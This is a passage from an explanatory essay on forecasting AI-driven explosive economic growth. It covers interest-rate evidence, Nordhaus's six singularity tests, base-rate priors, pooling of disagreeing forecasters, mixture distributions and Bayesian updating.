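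The two economists then added up the changes in interest rates in the three days around each of 26 releases of major AI models. If AI news had raised growth expectations, rates should have risen on those days. They fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on the model used for the estimate. News about government spending and taxes accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise in rates, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. The cause of the rise remains unclear. Expectations about AI could have spread slowly through company earnings reports and everyday use, which a three-day window would miss.

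Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, used much longer windows around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They also found that long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier.

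To test whether chance could explain this, they randomly moved the release dates within each year and, separately, shifted the whole series of yields forwards and backwards in time. For windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, the probability of results this extreme was 4% with the first method and 8% with the second. For windows of 30 trading days, it was 13% and 15%. This is moderate evidence that bond investors react to AI progress, but their reaction is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts for good news about growth.

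Investors may have become more pessimistic about growth. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, with *θ* at 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such reductions would total about 1.5 points, nearly all the growth CBO projects for the United States, which is hard to believe. Alternatively, each release may have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited wealth by 0.098 points. Their estimate would then have needed to start at 2.9% or more in 2022, which is not much more plausible.

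The falls make more sense if the benefits of AI are uneven. If AI makes shareholders rich while most households worry about their jobs, those households will want safe savings, and their demand can lower interest rates even as the economy speeds up. In a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to nearly zero. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields move in opposite directions after releases of open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, which companies keep to themselves. One possible explanation is that open models spread the gains more widely. But unequal gains can also raise rates, as in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), where people compete for wealth before AI arrives.

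Andrews and Farboodi also mention that AI could raise tax revenue and so make government bonds safer, which would lower their yields whatever happened to consumption. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down inflation, and investors may think this will let him keep rates low.

### How far to trust the bond market

Bond traders may not have thought much about explosive growth. Their reactions to model releases suggest that they pay attention to AI, but someone can follow AI news closely without considering how 10% growth would affect a thirty-year bond. Traders also read the same economists and official projections as everyone else. If those economists are wrong about AI, bond prices probably reflect the same error, so a low yield shouldn't count as wholly independent evidence.

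Traders who expect a singularity can bet on it by borrowing long-term bonds, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price. A thirty-year bond that pays everything at the end loses 26% of its price when its yield rises by one point. But if the yield first falls by half a point, the trader is down 16% and may have to close the trade before the yield rises. This makes it difficult to bet on distant events. The problem is smaller for dates in the next few years, because a trader can take her profit as soon as other people change their minds, without waiting for the singularity.

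The rule can also fail even if everyone expects the boom. Chow and colleagues cite work by Philip Trammell in which new products keep extra money valuable however rich people become. For example, if AI might soon offer a treatment for ageing, people could have good reason to save for it. The rule can also fail if people care mainly about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, because growth that lifts everyone equally doesn't make anybody feel richer. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

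Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to consumers' expectations. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*, big technology companies have issued more than $300 billion in bonds to pay for AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compares the effect to an increase of over 10% in the supply of long-term government debt. A further rise in real yields could therefore reflect companies' large need for cash, and would not by itself show that households expect to be rich.

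The companies' own spending suggests greater optimism. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and will probably invest about twice as much in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the result as high expected GDP growth with great uncertainty. However, managers may be investing to keep up with competitors, and a firm can profit by taking business from others without raising overall economic growth.

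### Nordhaus's six tests

A second check is whether economic statistics already look like the early stages of a singularity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) built a growth model for this purpose. In the model, output comes from a constant amount of labour and from "information capital", such as computers and software, which becomes 10% more productive every year. A fixed share of output goes into new capital.

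The result depends on how easily information capital can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make no difference to growth. If it is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and the economy becomes machines producing more machines. Output per unit of capital then rises with the technology at 10% a year, so the growth rate from reinvested output doubles about every seven years.

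In Nordhaus's simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passes 80%. Wages keep rising, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, although workers receive a tiny share of total income. A singularity can therefore occur without falling wages.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The table's last column gives a rough reading for 2026.

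| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Probably fails |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | Negative | Faster, but probably not because of AI |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 | Still rising |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Unclear, with investment rising fast |
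| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Probably rising faster |
| Productivity is speeding up outside information technology | Negative | No clear link with AI use |

The studies that Jones and Tonetti rely on give elasticities of substitution between capital and labour of 0.3 to 0.7, below Nordhaus's estimate. All of them concern earlier machines, so this test can't settle what AI will do.

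**Productivity.** Nordhaus found that total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Output per worker has grown faster since 2022, at 2.4% a year. This is the most encouraging change for people who expect acceleration, but the studies described earlier mostly attribute it to older causes, and 2.4% is ordinary for the past eighty years.

From 2000, the share of income going to capital rose by about 0.47 percentage points a year. Nordhaus's projection implies a share of roughly 40% in 2015, so on the same trend it would be about 45% now. A 2026 Reuters column reports that workers' share of GDP is still declining. Nordhaus warned that some of the rise in capital's share might come from housing or measurement error. If AI were taking over a great deal of work, capital's share should start rising by several points a year.

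**Investment.** If the five technology firms spend about $760 billion in 2026, that will equal 2.4% of American GDP, up from about 1.2% in 2025, although some of the money goes abroad. The Reuters column also quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will total $7.6 trillion over the next five years. An extra 1.2% of GDP a year is large for one industry but small compared with the national capital stock, which is worth more than two years of output. AI chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly. Such spending would have to keep growing for years before capital as a whole clearly grew faster than output.

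The fifth test needs more care now than when Nordhaus proposed it. His model assumes that information capital becomes cheaper, so a rising share of spending means firms are buying much more of it. Asia Business Daily cites a BlackRock figure that memory chip prices rose 17-fold in a year, and reports that American prices for software and accessories rose by 14% in the year to April. Some of the increase in AI spending therefore reflects higher prices. Computers' share of business income also rose in the dot-com boom and then fell back, so a few years of heavy spending prove little.

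**Other industries.** The sixth test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss digital progress. If statisticians underestimated improvements in computers, firms using them would appear to produce more from the same inputs, and measured productivity outside the technology industry would grow faster. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this up to 2014, and the more recent industry study described earlier doesn't show one either.

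In a paper published in final form in 2021, Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near" because four tests were negative or ambiguous and the two positive ones implied a date about a century away. The 2026 data slightly weaken his productivity result and strengthen the substitution result, so they give little reason to reverse his conclusion about his model.

Robin Hanson discussed an early draft of Nordhaus's paper in the Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model*. He praised Nordhaus for setting a good standard but noted that Nordhaus's model is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity. The data count against the idea that computers will gradually replace labour at a steady rate. They are much less informative about the idea that AI will take over research, because acceleration could then begin inside a few laboratories while capital's share of national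 income hardly moved. Nordhaus distinguishes the two mechanisms and tests only the first.

Extending slow trends in a straight line is also a problem because a singularity is by definition a departure from them. In Nordhaus's own simulation, explosive growth takes about 70 years to appear, and an economist who tested that economy in its first decades might have found only faint signs of it. The tests are more useful for regularly checking for signs of a singularity, as Nordhaus intended, than for forecasting the next hundred years.

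### Which indicators would move first

Investment should rise before growth does, because companies have to build data centres before AI can do much work in them. It has already risen, but it would also have risen if investors were mistaken. The share of research that AI does inside AI laboratories is another early indicator, and a more direct one for theories of automated research. Long-term real interest rates could in principle rise years before growth does, but only if enough traders became convinced it was coming, and so far these rates have fallen in response to AI news.

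The next signs should appear in firms and industries that use AI heavily. They would produce more per worker than similar ones without it, and the difference would grow as the models improved. In software, released products are a better measure than lines of code, because much of the gain in lines of code did not carry over to releases. If AI then spread through the economy, capital's share of income would rise, followed by productivity in industries that AI had barely affected before.

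National GDP growth would probably be among the last statistics to change. It varies so much from year to year that one year at 4% would be weak evidence. Three or four such years in a row would be much harder to explain as chance, but by then a fast singularity might be well under way. CBO's long-run productivity forecast would change later still, because it is based mainly on past growth.

Someone who expects a singularity by 2045 therefore can't dismiss every indicator by saying it is too early to tell. If AI will do half the world's work by 2042, as in the illustrative forecast, heavy users of AI should be clearly more productive than light users by the early 2030s. Someone who expects ordinary growth should also decide in advance which results would change their mind.

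### What GDP can miss

GDP growth can change little while a technology changes daily life, because GDP values goods and services at their market prices. Suppose people spend 2% of their money on an AI service. Every year its price halves and they use 50% more of it, so their spending on it falls by a quarter. The service adds about 1 point to GDP growth in the first year (50% of 2%), 0.75 points in the second, and less each year after that. After ten years, people use the service 58 times as much, but it has added less than 4% to GDP in total.

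This may not be an error. If people use something 58 times as much because it has become almost free, the extra uses are probably worth little to them. Nordhaus found that American spending has, on the whole, shifted slightly away from the goods whose prices fall fastest, which slows overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

GDP can be misleading when something people used to pay for becomes free. If a patient gets equally good advice from a free AI model instead of paying a doctor $150, GDP falls by $150 until the doctor finds other paid work, even though the patient is better off. New products are also hard to measure because they have no earlier price for comparison. But these errors would have to be enormous to hide growth of 30% a year, which would also require vast amounts of construction, energy and transport that statisticians can count.

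Economists can measure welfare more directly by asking how much people would pay for an improvement. Jones values a life at $10 million, a standard American figure, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. He applies this to the danger of an AI catastrophe, but the method also works for medicine. If AI lowered everyone's yearly risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be worth $10,000 per person each year, or about a tenth of GDP. If the drugs were cheap enough, almost none of that benefit would appear in the growth statistics. By the same measure, an AI boom that raised everyone's yearly risk of death by 0.1 points would need to raise income by about a tenth to leave people as well off as before.

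## Combining the forecasts into one probability distribution

An analyst can combine a singularity date and a growth projection into one probability distribution by giving each kind of future a weight. She sets a starting probability from past cases, adjusts it for what she knows about AI, and pools the views of forecasters who disagree. Then she builds the distribution, picks the summary she needs for her decision, and updates the distribution as new information arrives. The example below is the chance that growth of 30% a year begins by 2050. All the weights are illustrative.

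### A starting probability

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to set a starting probability for a new one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to do this with very little information. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the daily chance never changes and that, before the first day, it could equally well have been anything from 0 to 1. The same assumptions give a rule for events that have never happened. After *n* trials without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

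*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

A century of steady growth amounts to 100 yearly trials without an explosion. The chance of an explosion in the 24 years to 2050 is then 24/125, or 19%.

That is too high, because the rule starts out absurdly optimistic. Before any trials, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and he replaces the 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability". If this is 1/*N*, the usual version of his formula is

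*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

When *N* is 2, this is Laplace's rule again. When *N* is 300, the century of steady growth gives 24/423, or about 6%.

Davidson's own forecast is for AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He counts from 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 4%. He chose 1/300 after comparing four reference classes:

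- Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but they are all successes. He gets values from 1/3,000 to 1/50.
- Transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build now. If there are ten of them, a high probability for each would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs every decade. This suggests a limit of about 1/100.
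- Developments that transformed work and society. Two such events in history, adjusted for the pace of progress at the time, suggest a limit of 1/130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians settle at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. This class has the best data, but Davidson considers it the least relevant.

Increasing the assumed probability that the first trial succeeds from 1/3,000 to 1/50 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.5% to 12%. The chance is higher still if a trial is defined as a fixed percentage increase in research or computing instead of a year, because both are growing fast. Davidson's weighted average of several versions of the model is 8%, and he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

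The table applies the same methods to explosive growth.

| Reference class | Assumption | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years of steady growth | Laplace's rule | 19% |
| 100 years of steady growth | First-trial probability of 1/300 | 6% |
| Two transitions in 12,000 years (farming and industry) | Equal chance every year | 0.4% |
| Two transitions in 12,000 years | Equal chance every time output doubles | 12% |
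| Five technologies that people expected to transform the economy | Laplace's rule | 14% |
| Five technologies that people expected to transform the economy | First-trial probability of 1/50 | 2% |

The two rows about transitions are based on the same history, but their probabilities differ thirtyfold because one counts years and the other counts doublings of world output. On Roodman's figures, output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BC, with two transitions, or one for every seven or eight doublings. At 3% growth, it will double once more by 2050. Counting doublings makes more sense than counting years, because far more happens in a modern decade than in an ancient one. But neither transition led to growth of 30% a year, and industrialisation took generations, so even the 12% from counting doublings is generous.

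The five technologies might be railways, electricity, nuclear power, computers and the internet, none of which caused explosive growth. Those rows also assume that AI will have had its full effect by 2050.

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, calls the approach useless because a "first trial" isn't a clear event and has no sensible probability. This is a fair complaint about the name, but a forecaster can avoid it by restating the probability as a length of time. In Davidson's usual version, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is the same as an even chance of success within 299 years, which people can at least argue about. The choice of number is still subjective. A starting probability of 5% for explosive growth falls well inside the table's range, but so would 2% or 10%.

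### How far to trust detailed models

The starting probability leaves out nearly everything we know about AI. Davidson's framework bases it only on the amount of effort so far and the fact that this effort hadn't produced AGI by 2020. It doesn't account for how close AI systems are to AGI, which he accepts is the most important evidence for some people.

Growth models use much more information. One way to combine a model with a base rate is to ask how likely the model is to be right about the economy's structure, and to use the base rate otherwise:

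probability = *w* × (model's answer) + (1 − *w*) × (base rate)

The weight *w* given to a model affects the combined probability more than most of the model's equations do. If the model's probability of explosive growth by 2050 is 60% and the base rate is 5%, the combined probability is 10.5% when *w* is 10% and 21.5% when *w* is 30%.

Economists tend to give detailed models of explosive growth a low weight. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, they justified modest forecasts partly by historical base rates. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts that Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years and was sceptical of longer forecasts of how AI might change research. There are good reasons for this caution. A model works only if all its essential assumptions hold, yet each added detail can make it more convincing. Forecasters have also found it hard to beat simple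 trends.

The best argument for the models is that a base rate applies only while the process behind it stays the same. The population curves, for example, stopped fitting once birth rates fell. The century of steady growth happened in an economy where people did all the research. If AI takes over that work, a model that includes the change should be a better guide than the historical record.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential AI forecasting models as thoroughly as climate and macroeconomic models, including by challenging their main assumptions and comparing their predictions with outcomes. Few of the models have been tested in any similar way, so a *w* well below one half seems reasonable for now.

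A reader can do a simple version of this test by varying the most doubtful input. For example, published estimates of the returns to software research fall on both sides of the level needed for an explosion. A model this sensitive to one input is useful for showing what to measure next, but its headline probability depends mostly on the value the modeller chose.

### Pooling forecasters who disagree

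Suppose an economist gives explosive growth by 2050 a 1% chance and an AI researcher gives it 50%. The average is 25.5%. Another common method uses the geometric mean of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The two forecasts have odds of 1/99 and 1. The square root of their product is about 0.10, which is a probability of about 9%.

Averaging the probabilities is right if one forecaster has the correct picture and we don't know which. If one says 1%, the other says 50%, and each is equally likely to be right, the combined probability is 25.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging, including for a reader who would trust an expert's forecast but has two experts to choose from.

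The geometric mean suits forecasters who have each weighed all the arguments and hold different evidence about the same question. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so it is natural to combine the forecasts as odds. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, this method had a slightly lower (better) Brier score than the arithmetic mean, 0.116 against 0.122. Few of those questions concerned events as unusual as a singularity.

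The geometric mean also conveniently gives the same result whether we pool the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both forecasters see news that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean gives 23% in either order, while averaging gives 51% if we pool first and 39% if we update first.

The difference disappears if we also change how much we trust each forecaster. The AI researcher considered the news about twice as likely as the economist did, so her weight should rise from one half to about two thirds. With the new weights, the average of the updated forecasts is also 51%. So averaging is consistent too, provided that we update the weights according to how well each forecaster predicted the news.

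Extreme forecasts affect the two methods differently. If the economist says one in a million instead of 1%, the average hardly moves, from 25.5% to 25%, but the geometric mean drops from 9% to 0.1%. With the geometric mean, one overconfident sceptic can almost override everybody else. The average has the opposite weakness, since it barely reflects the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million.

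The dispute over explosive growth involves both kinds of disagreement. The two sides disagree about whether AI will remove the economy's bottlenecks, and at most one can be right. Within each side, people mostly weigh similar evidence differently. A reasonable compromise is to combine the forecasts within each side using the geometric mean of the odds, then take a weighted average of the two results. If two optimists say 40% and 60%, their pooled forecast is 50%. If two sceptics say 0.5% and 2%, theirs is 1%. With a 10% weight on the optimists' view of the economy, the combined forecast is about 6%.

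The pooling method affects ranges as well as single probabilities. For growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, the median of the economists' 90th percentiles is 7.0%, but when Karger and colleagues average the economists' whole distributions, the 90th percentile is 8.4%. The median describes a typical economist's upper limit, while the averaged distribution includes the possibility that an outlier is right. The researchers prefer the median for their main results and cite evidence that it may be more accurate, but averaging is safer for anyone preparing for extremes.

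#### When a crowd is worth only a few people

A large group of forecasters contains less information than its size suggests if they share assumptions. When the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 69 economists in the survey are worth about three independent forecasters, and a thousand economists would be worth hardly more.

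The same applies to forecasting methods. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and consider this stronger evidence because several independent methods agree. The methods are probably less independent than that suggests, because people who answer surveys read about the models, and all the forecasters watch the same AI systems improve.

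Authors and funders overlap too. The economist Basil Halperin helped write the survey, the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, the paper that finds today's research loop too weak, and the study of interest rates. Open Philanthropy, which published Roodman's and Davidson's reports, also paid for the survey. This overlap doesn't make any of the work wrong, and the conclusions vary a good deal, but a reader who treats these sources as independent will be too confident.

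A forecast that serves its author's interests also deserves less weight than one that goes against them. AI companies need investors to believe that their products will be extremely valuable, and their staff often own shares. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. These interests don't always favour early dates, since a company that fears regulation may prefer to keep evidence of rapid progress to itself. A commentator known for a bold date also has a reputational reason to defend it, and an economist may worry about looking foolish if she forecasts 20% growth.

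### Building the mixture

The next step is to give whole paths for the economy weights and combine them into one distribution, called a mixture. The three paths below show output in 2050 as a multiple of output in 2026.

| Path | Weight | Output in 2050 | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% growth throughout | 75% | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| 3.5% growth throughout | 20% | 2.28 | 0.46 |
| 1.8% until 2040, then 30% | 5% | 17.7 | 0.88 |
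| Mixture | 100% | Median 1.53 | Mean 2.49 |

The median equals the baseline because the baseline has more than half the weight. The mean is much higher, and the explosive path accounts for over a third of it despite having only 5% of the weight.

Output would reach the mean of 2.49 if it grew by 3.9% a year, but none of the three paths has that growth rate. The explosive path averages 12.7% a year over the whole period, and the weighted average of the three rates is 2.7%. Averaging output gives a higher figure than averaging growth rates because fast growth compounds. People with identical beliefs could therefore correctly report 1.8%, 2.7% or 3.9% as their forecast, depending on how they summarize those beliefs.

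The weights are guesses, so it is worth changing them. Each row below changes one feature of the original mixture.

| Change | Median | Mean | Growth rate that reaches the mean | Explosive path's share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.53 | 2.49 | 3.9% | 36% |
| Explosive path 1%, baseline 79% | 1.53 | 1.85 | 2.6% | 10% |
| Explosive path 20%, baseline 60% | 1.53 | 4.92 | 6.9% | 72% |
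| 3.5% growth 50%, baseline 45% | 2.28 | 2.72 | 4.3% | 33% |
| Explosion starts in 2045 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.6% | 14% |
| Explosion starts in 2030 | 1.53 | 11.8 | 10.8% | 86% |

Quadrupling the weight on explosive growth leaves the median unchanged and almost doubles the mean. The starting date matters even more. Explosive growth starting in 2030 would multiply output by about 200 by 2050, more than the hundredfold increase that Erdil and Besiroglu think land and energy would allow. Capping the increase at a hundredfold lowers the mean from 11.8 to 6.6.

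A more realistic mixture would give each path its own range. If growth on the baseline path has a standard deviation of half a percentage point a year, the faster paths raise the mixture's median from 1.53 to about 1.6.

The mixture matters much less to someone who shares the economists' view of AI. Karger and colleagues extend their economists' forecasts to 2050 and get an American GDP of $54.7 trillion after rapid AI progress, only 25% more than the unconditional $43.7 trillion. Because these paths are so close, the mean and the median are nearly the same, and changing the weights hardly moves either.

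The mixture should also include a path on which AI causes a catastrophe, and economic growth might look normal until it happens. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, as expecting that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". Adding a 2% chance of extinction, by moving that weight from the baseline to a path with no output, lowers mean output only from 2.49 to 2.46, so output is the wrong measure of that risk.

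### Choosing a summary for a decision

The right summary depends on how much harm errors of different sizes would do. The median minimises the average size of the error, while the mean minimises the average squared error, which gives large errors much more influence. A budget office that needs one figure for tax revenue should use something close to the median. If a government based its borrowing on the mean of 2.49, output would fall short of that figure on paths with a combined weight of 95%.

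An insurer needs the tail of the distribution, not just the median or average. Suppose it sells a policy that pays $1 million if growth explodes by 2050. If the probability of that is 5%, the median payout is zero and the average is $50,000. But either every policy pays or none does, so selling more of them doesn't spread the risk. An insurer with 10,000 policies has a 5% chance of owing $10 billion and has to plan for that amount.

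For many decisions, the exact probability doesn't matter. Preparing for a scenario is worthwhile if its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the benefit if the scenario occurs. Suppose a state unemployment office could spend $10 million on a system that handles a sudden flood of claims, and the system would save $2 billion if growth exploded. The break-even probability is 0.5%, so the economist at 1% and the AI researcher at 50% should both approve it. A $400 million system with the same benefit breaks even at 20%. The economist and the researcher would disagree about this one, and the two pooling methods would lead to different decisions, because one gives 25.5% and the other 9%. Refining the probability is worth the time only when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

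Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using AGI forecasts to choose scenarios for planning, as defence planners do with contingencies they consider unlikely. They say safety measures should respond to what AI can do, help for workers can respond to changes in the labour market, and investment in innovation should continue whatever the timeline. They also want planners to agree in advance on triggers for rethinking the plan, such as AI doing more than half of AI research. They acknowledge that this may be too slow if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect.

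#### When tiny probabilities seem to decide everything

If choices are based on the mean, a very small chance of an enormous outcome could determine all of them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes a scenario in which growth jumps to 30% a year after 2026. By 2050, output would be about 540 times its 2026 level. Moving 1 percentage point of weight from the baseline to this path raises mean output in 2050 from 2.49 to 7.9 times the 2026 level. Someone could always imagine a still larger outcome, and including it would raise the mean further.

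Part of the answer is that people value each extra unit of output less as they get richer. If doubling someone's income is worth the same to her however rich she is, she should average the logarithm of output. The original mixture is then worth as much to her as a guaranteed 1.88-fold increase in output. Adding the 540-fold path raises this figure by only 6%, to 1.99, though it more than triples the mean.

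Logarithms don't help with catastrophes, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of extinction would outweigh everything else. A planner has to give such losses a large but finite value, for example one based on what people pay to avoid a small risk of death. Reasonable people will choose different values, and some decisions will depend on which value they use.

A decision also depends on how much the action would change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change that 20%. If nobody can influence an outcome, its size shouldn't affect what anyone does about it. And if a policy is as likely to make a catastrophe worse as to prevent it, the size of the catastrophe isn't a reason to adopt the policy.

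The objection is strongest against probabilities such as one in a billion, which are easy to make up and impossible to estimate. It is much weaker against 5% or even 1%, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. There is no agreed threshold below which a probability can be ignored, but the objection doesn't justify treating 5% as zero.

### Updating when news arrives

Bayes' rule gives the size of each update:

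new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if explosive growth is coming, divided by its probability otherwise. A starting probability of 5% is equivalent to odds of 1/19. News with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3/19, or a probability of 13.6%. If the other two paths keep their relative weights, the mean of the mixture rises from 2.49 to 3.87, but the median stays at 1.53.

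Most real evidence for the explosive path also favours the middle path, with 3.5% growth, over the baseline. Suppose the news is three times as likely on the explosive path as on the baseline, and twice as likely on the middle path as on the baseline. Multiplying the baseline, middle and explosive weights by 1, 2 and 3, then rescaling them to sum to 100%, gives about 58%, 31% and 11.5%. The explosive path gains less than before because a strong but ordinary boom would also explain much of the news. Faster productivity growth, for example, would fit both the middle and explosive paths. AI doing most AI research would distinguish them better.

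It is best to estimate both probabilities before the news arrives. Suppose a forecaster decides that productivity growth of 4% next year has a 30% chance if an explosion is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. If that growth happens, her probability of an explosion rises from 5% to 13.6%. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.9 and her probability falls to 3.9%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two updated probabilities average 5%, which is where she started. If she expects next year's news to raise her probability on average, she should raise it now.

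Two independent pieces of news, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise her probability from 5% to 32%. But if the second is another report about the same data, its ratio is close to 1, and her probability should stay near the 13.6% she reached after the first.

### Common errors

Most mistakes in combining these forecasts leave signs that a reader can check for.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
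| Relying on one reference class | The answer changes many times over when the trials are doublings of output instead of years |
| Pooling answers to different questions | One forecast is about AGI and another about GDP |
| Dropping a condition | The original says "if AI automates research", but the summary doesn't |
| Counting evidence twice | Several sources rely on the same measurements, such as METR's task lengths |
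| Treating the median as the whole forecast | The headline would be the same with a 0% or a 20% chance of explosive growth |
| Presenting the mean as the expected path | The headline growth rate matches none of the scenarios |
| Updating in one direction | Fast progress raises the probability, but slow progress never lowers it |

False precision is harder to spot because the arithmetic can be correct. The best test is to change each weight a little and see whether the decision changes. If a plan looks good at a probability of 5% and bad at 4%, it depends on a difference that nobody can justify. Looking for a cheaper or more flexible plan will then usually help more than refining the estimate.
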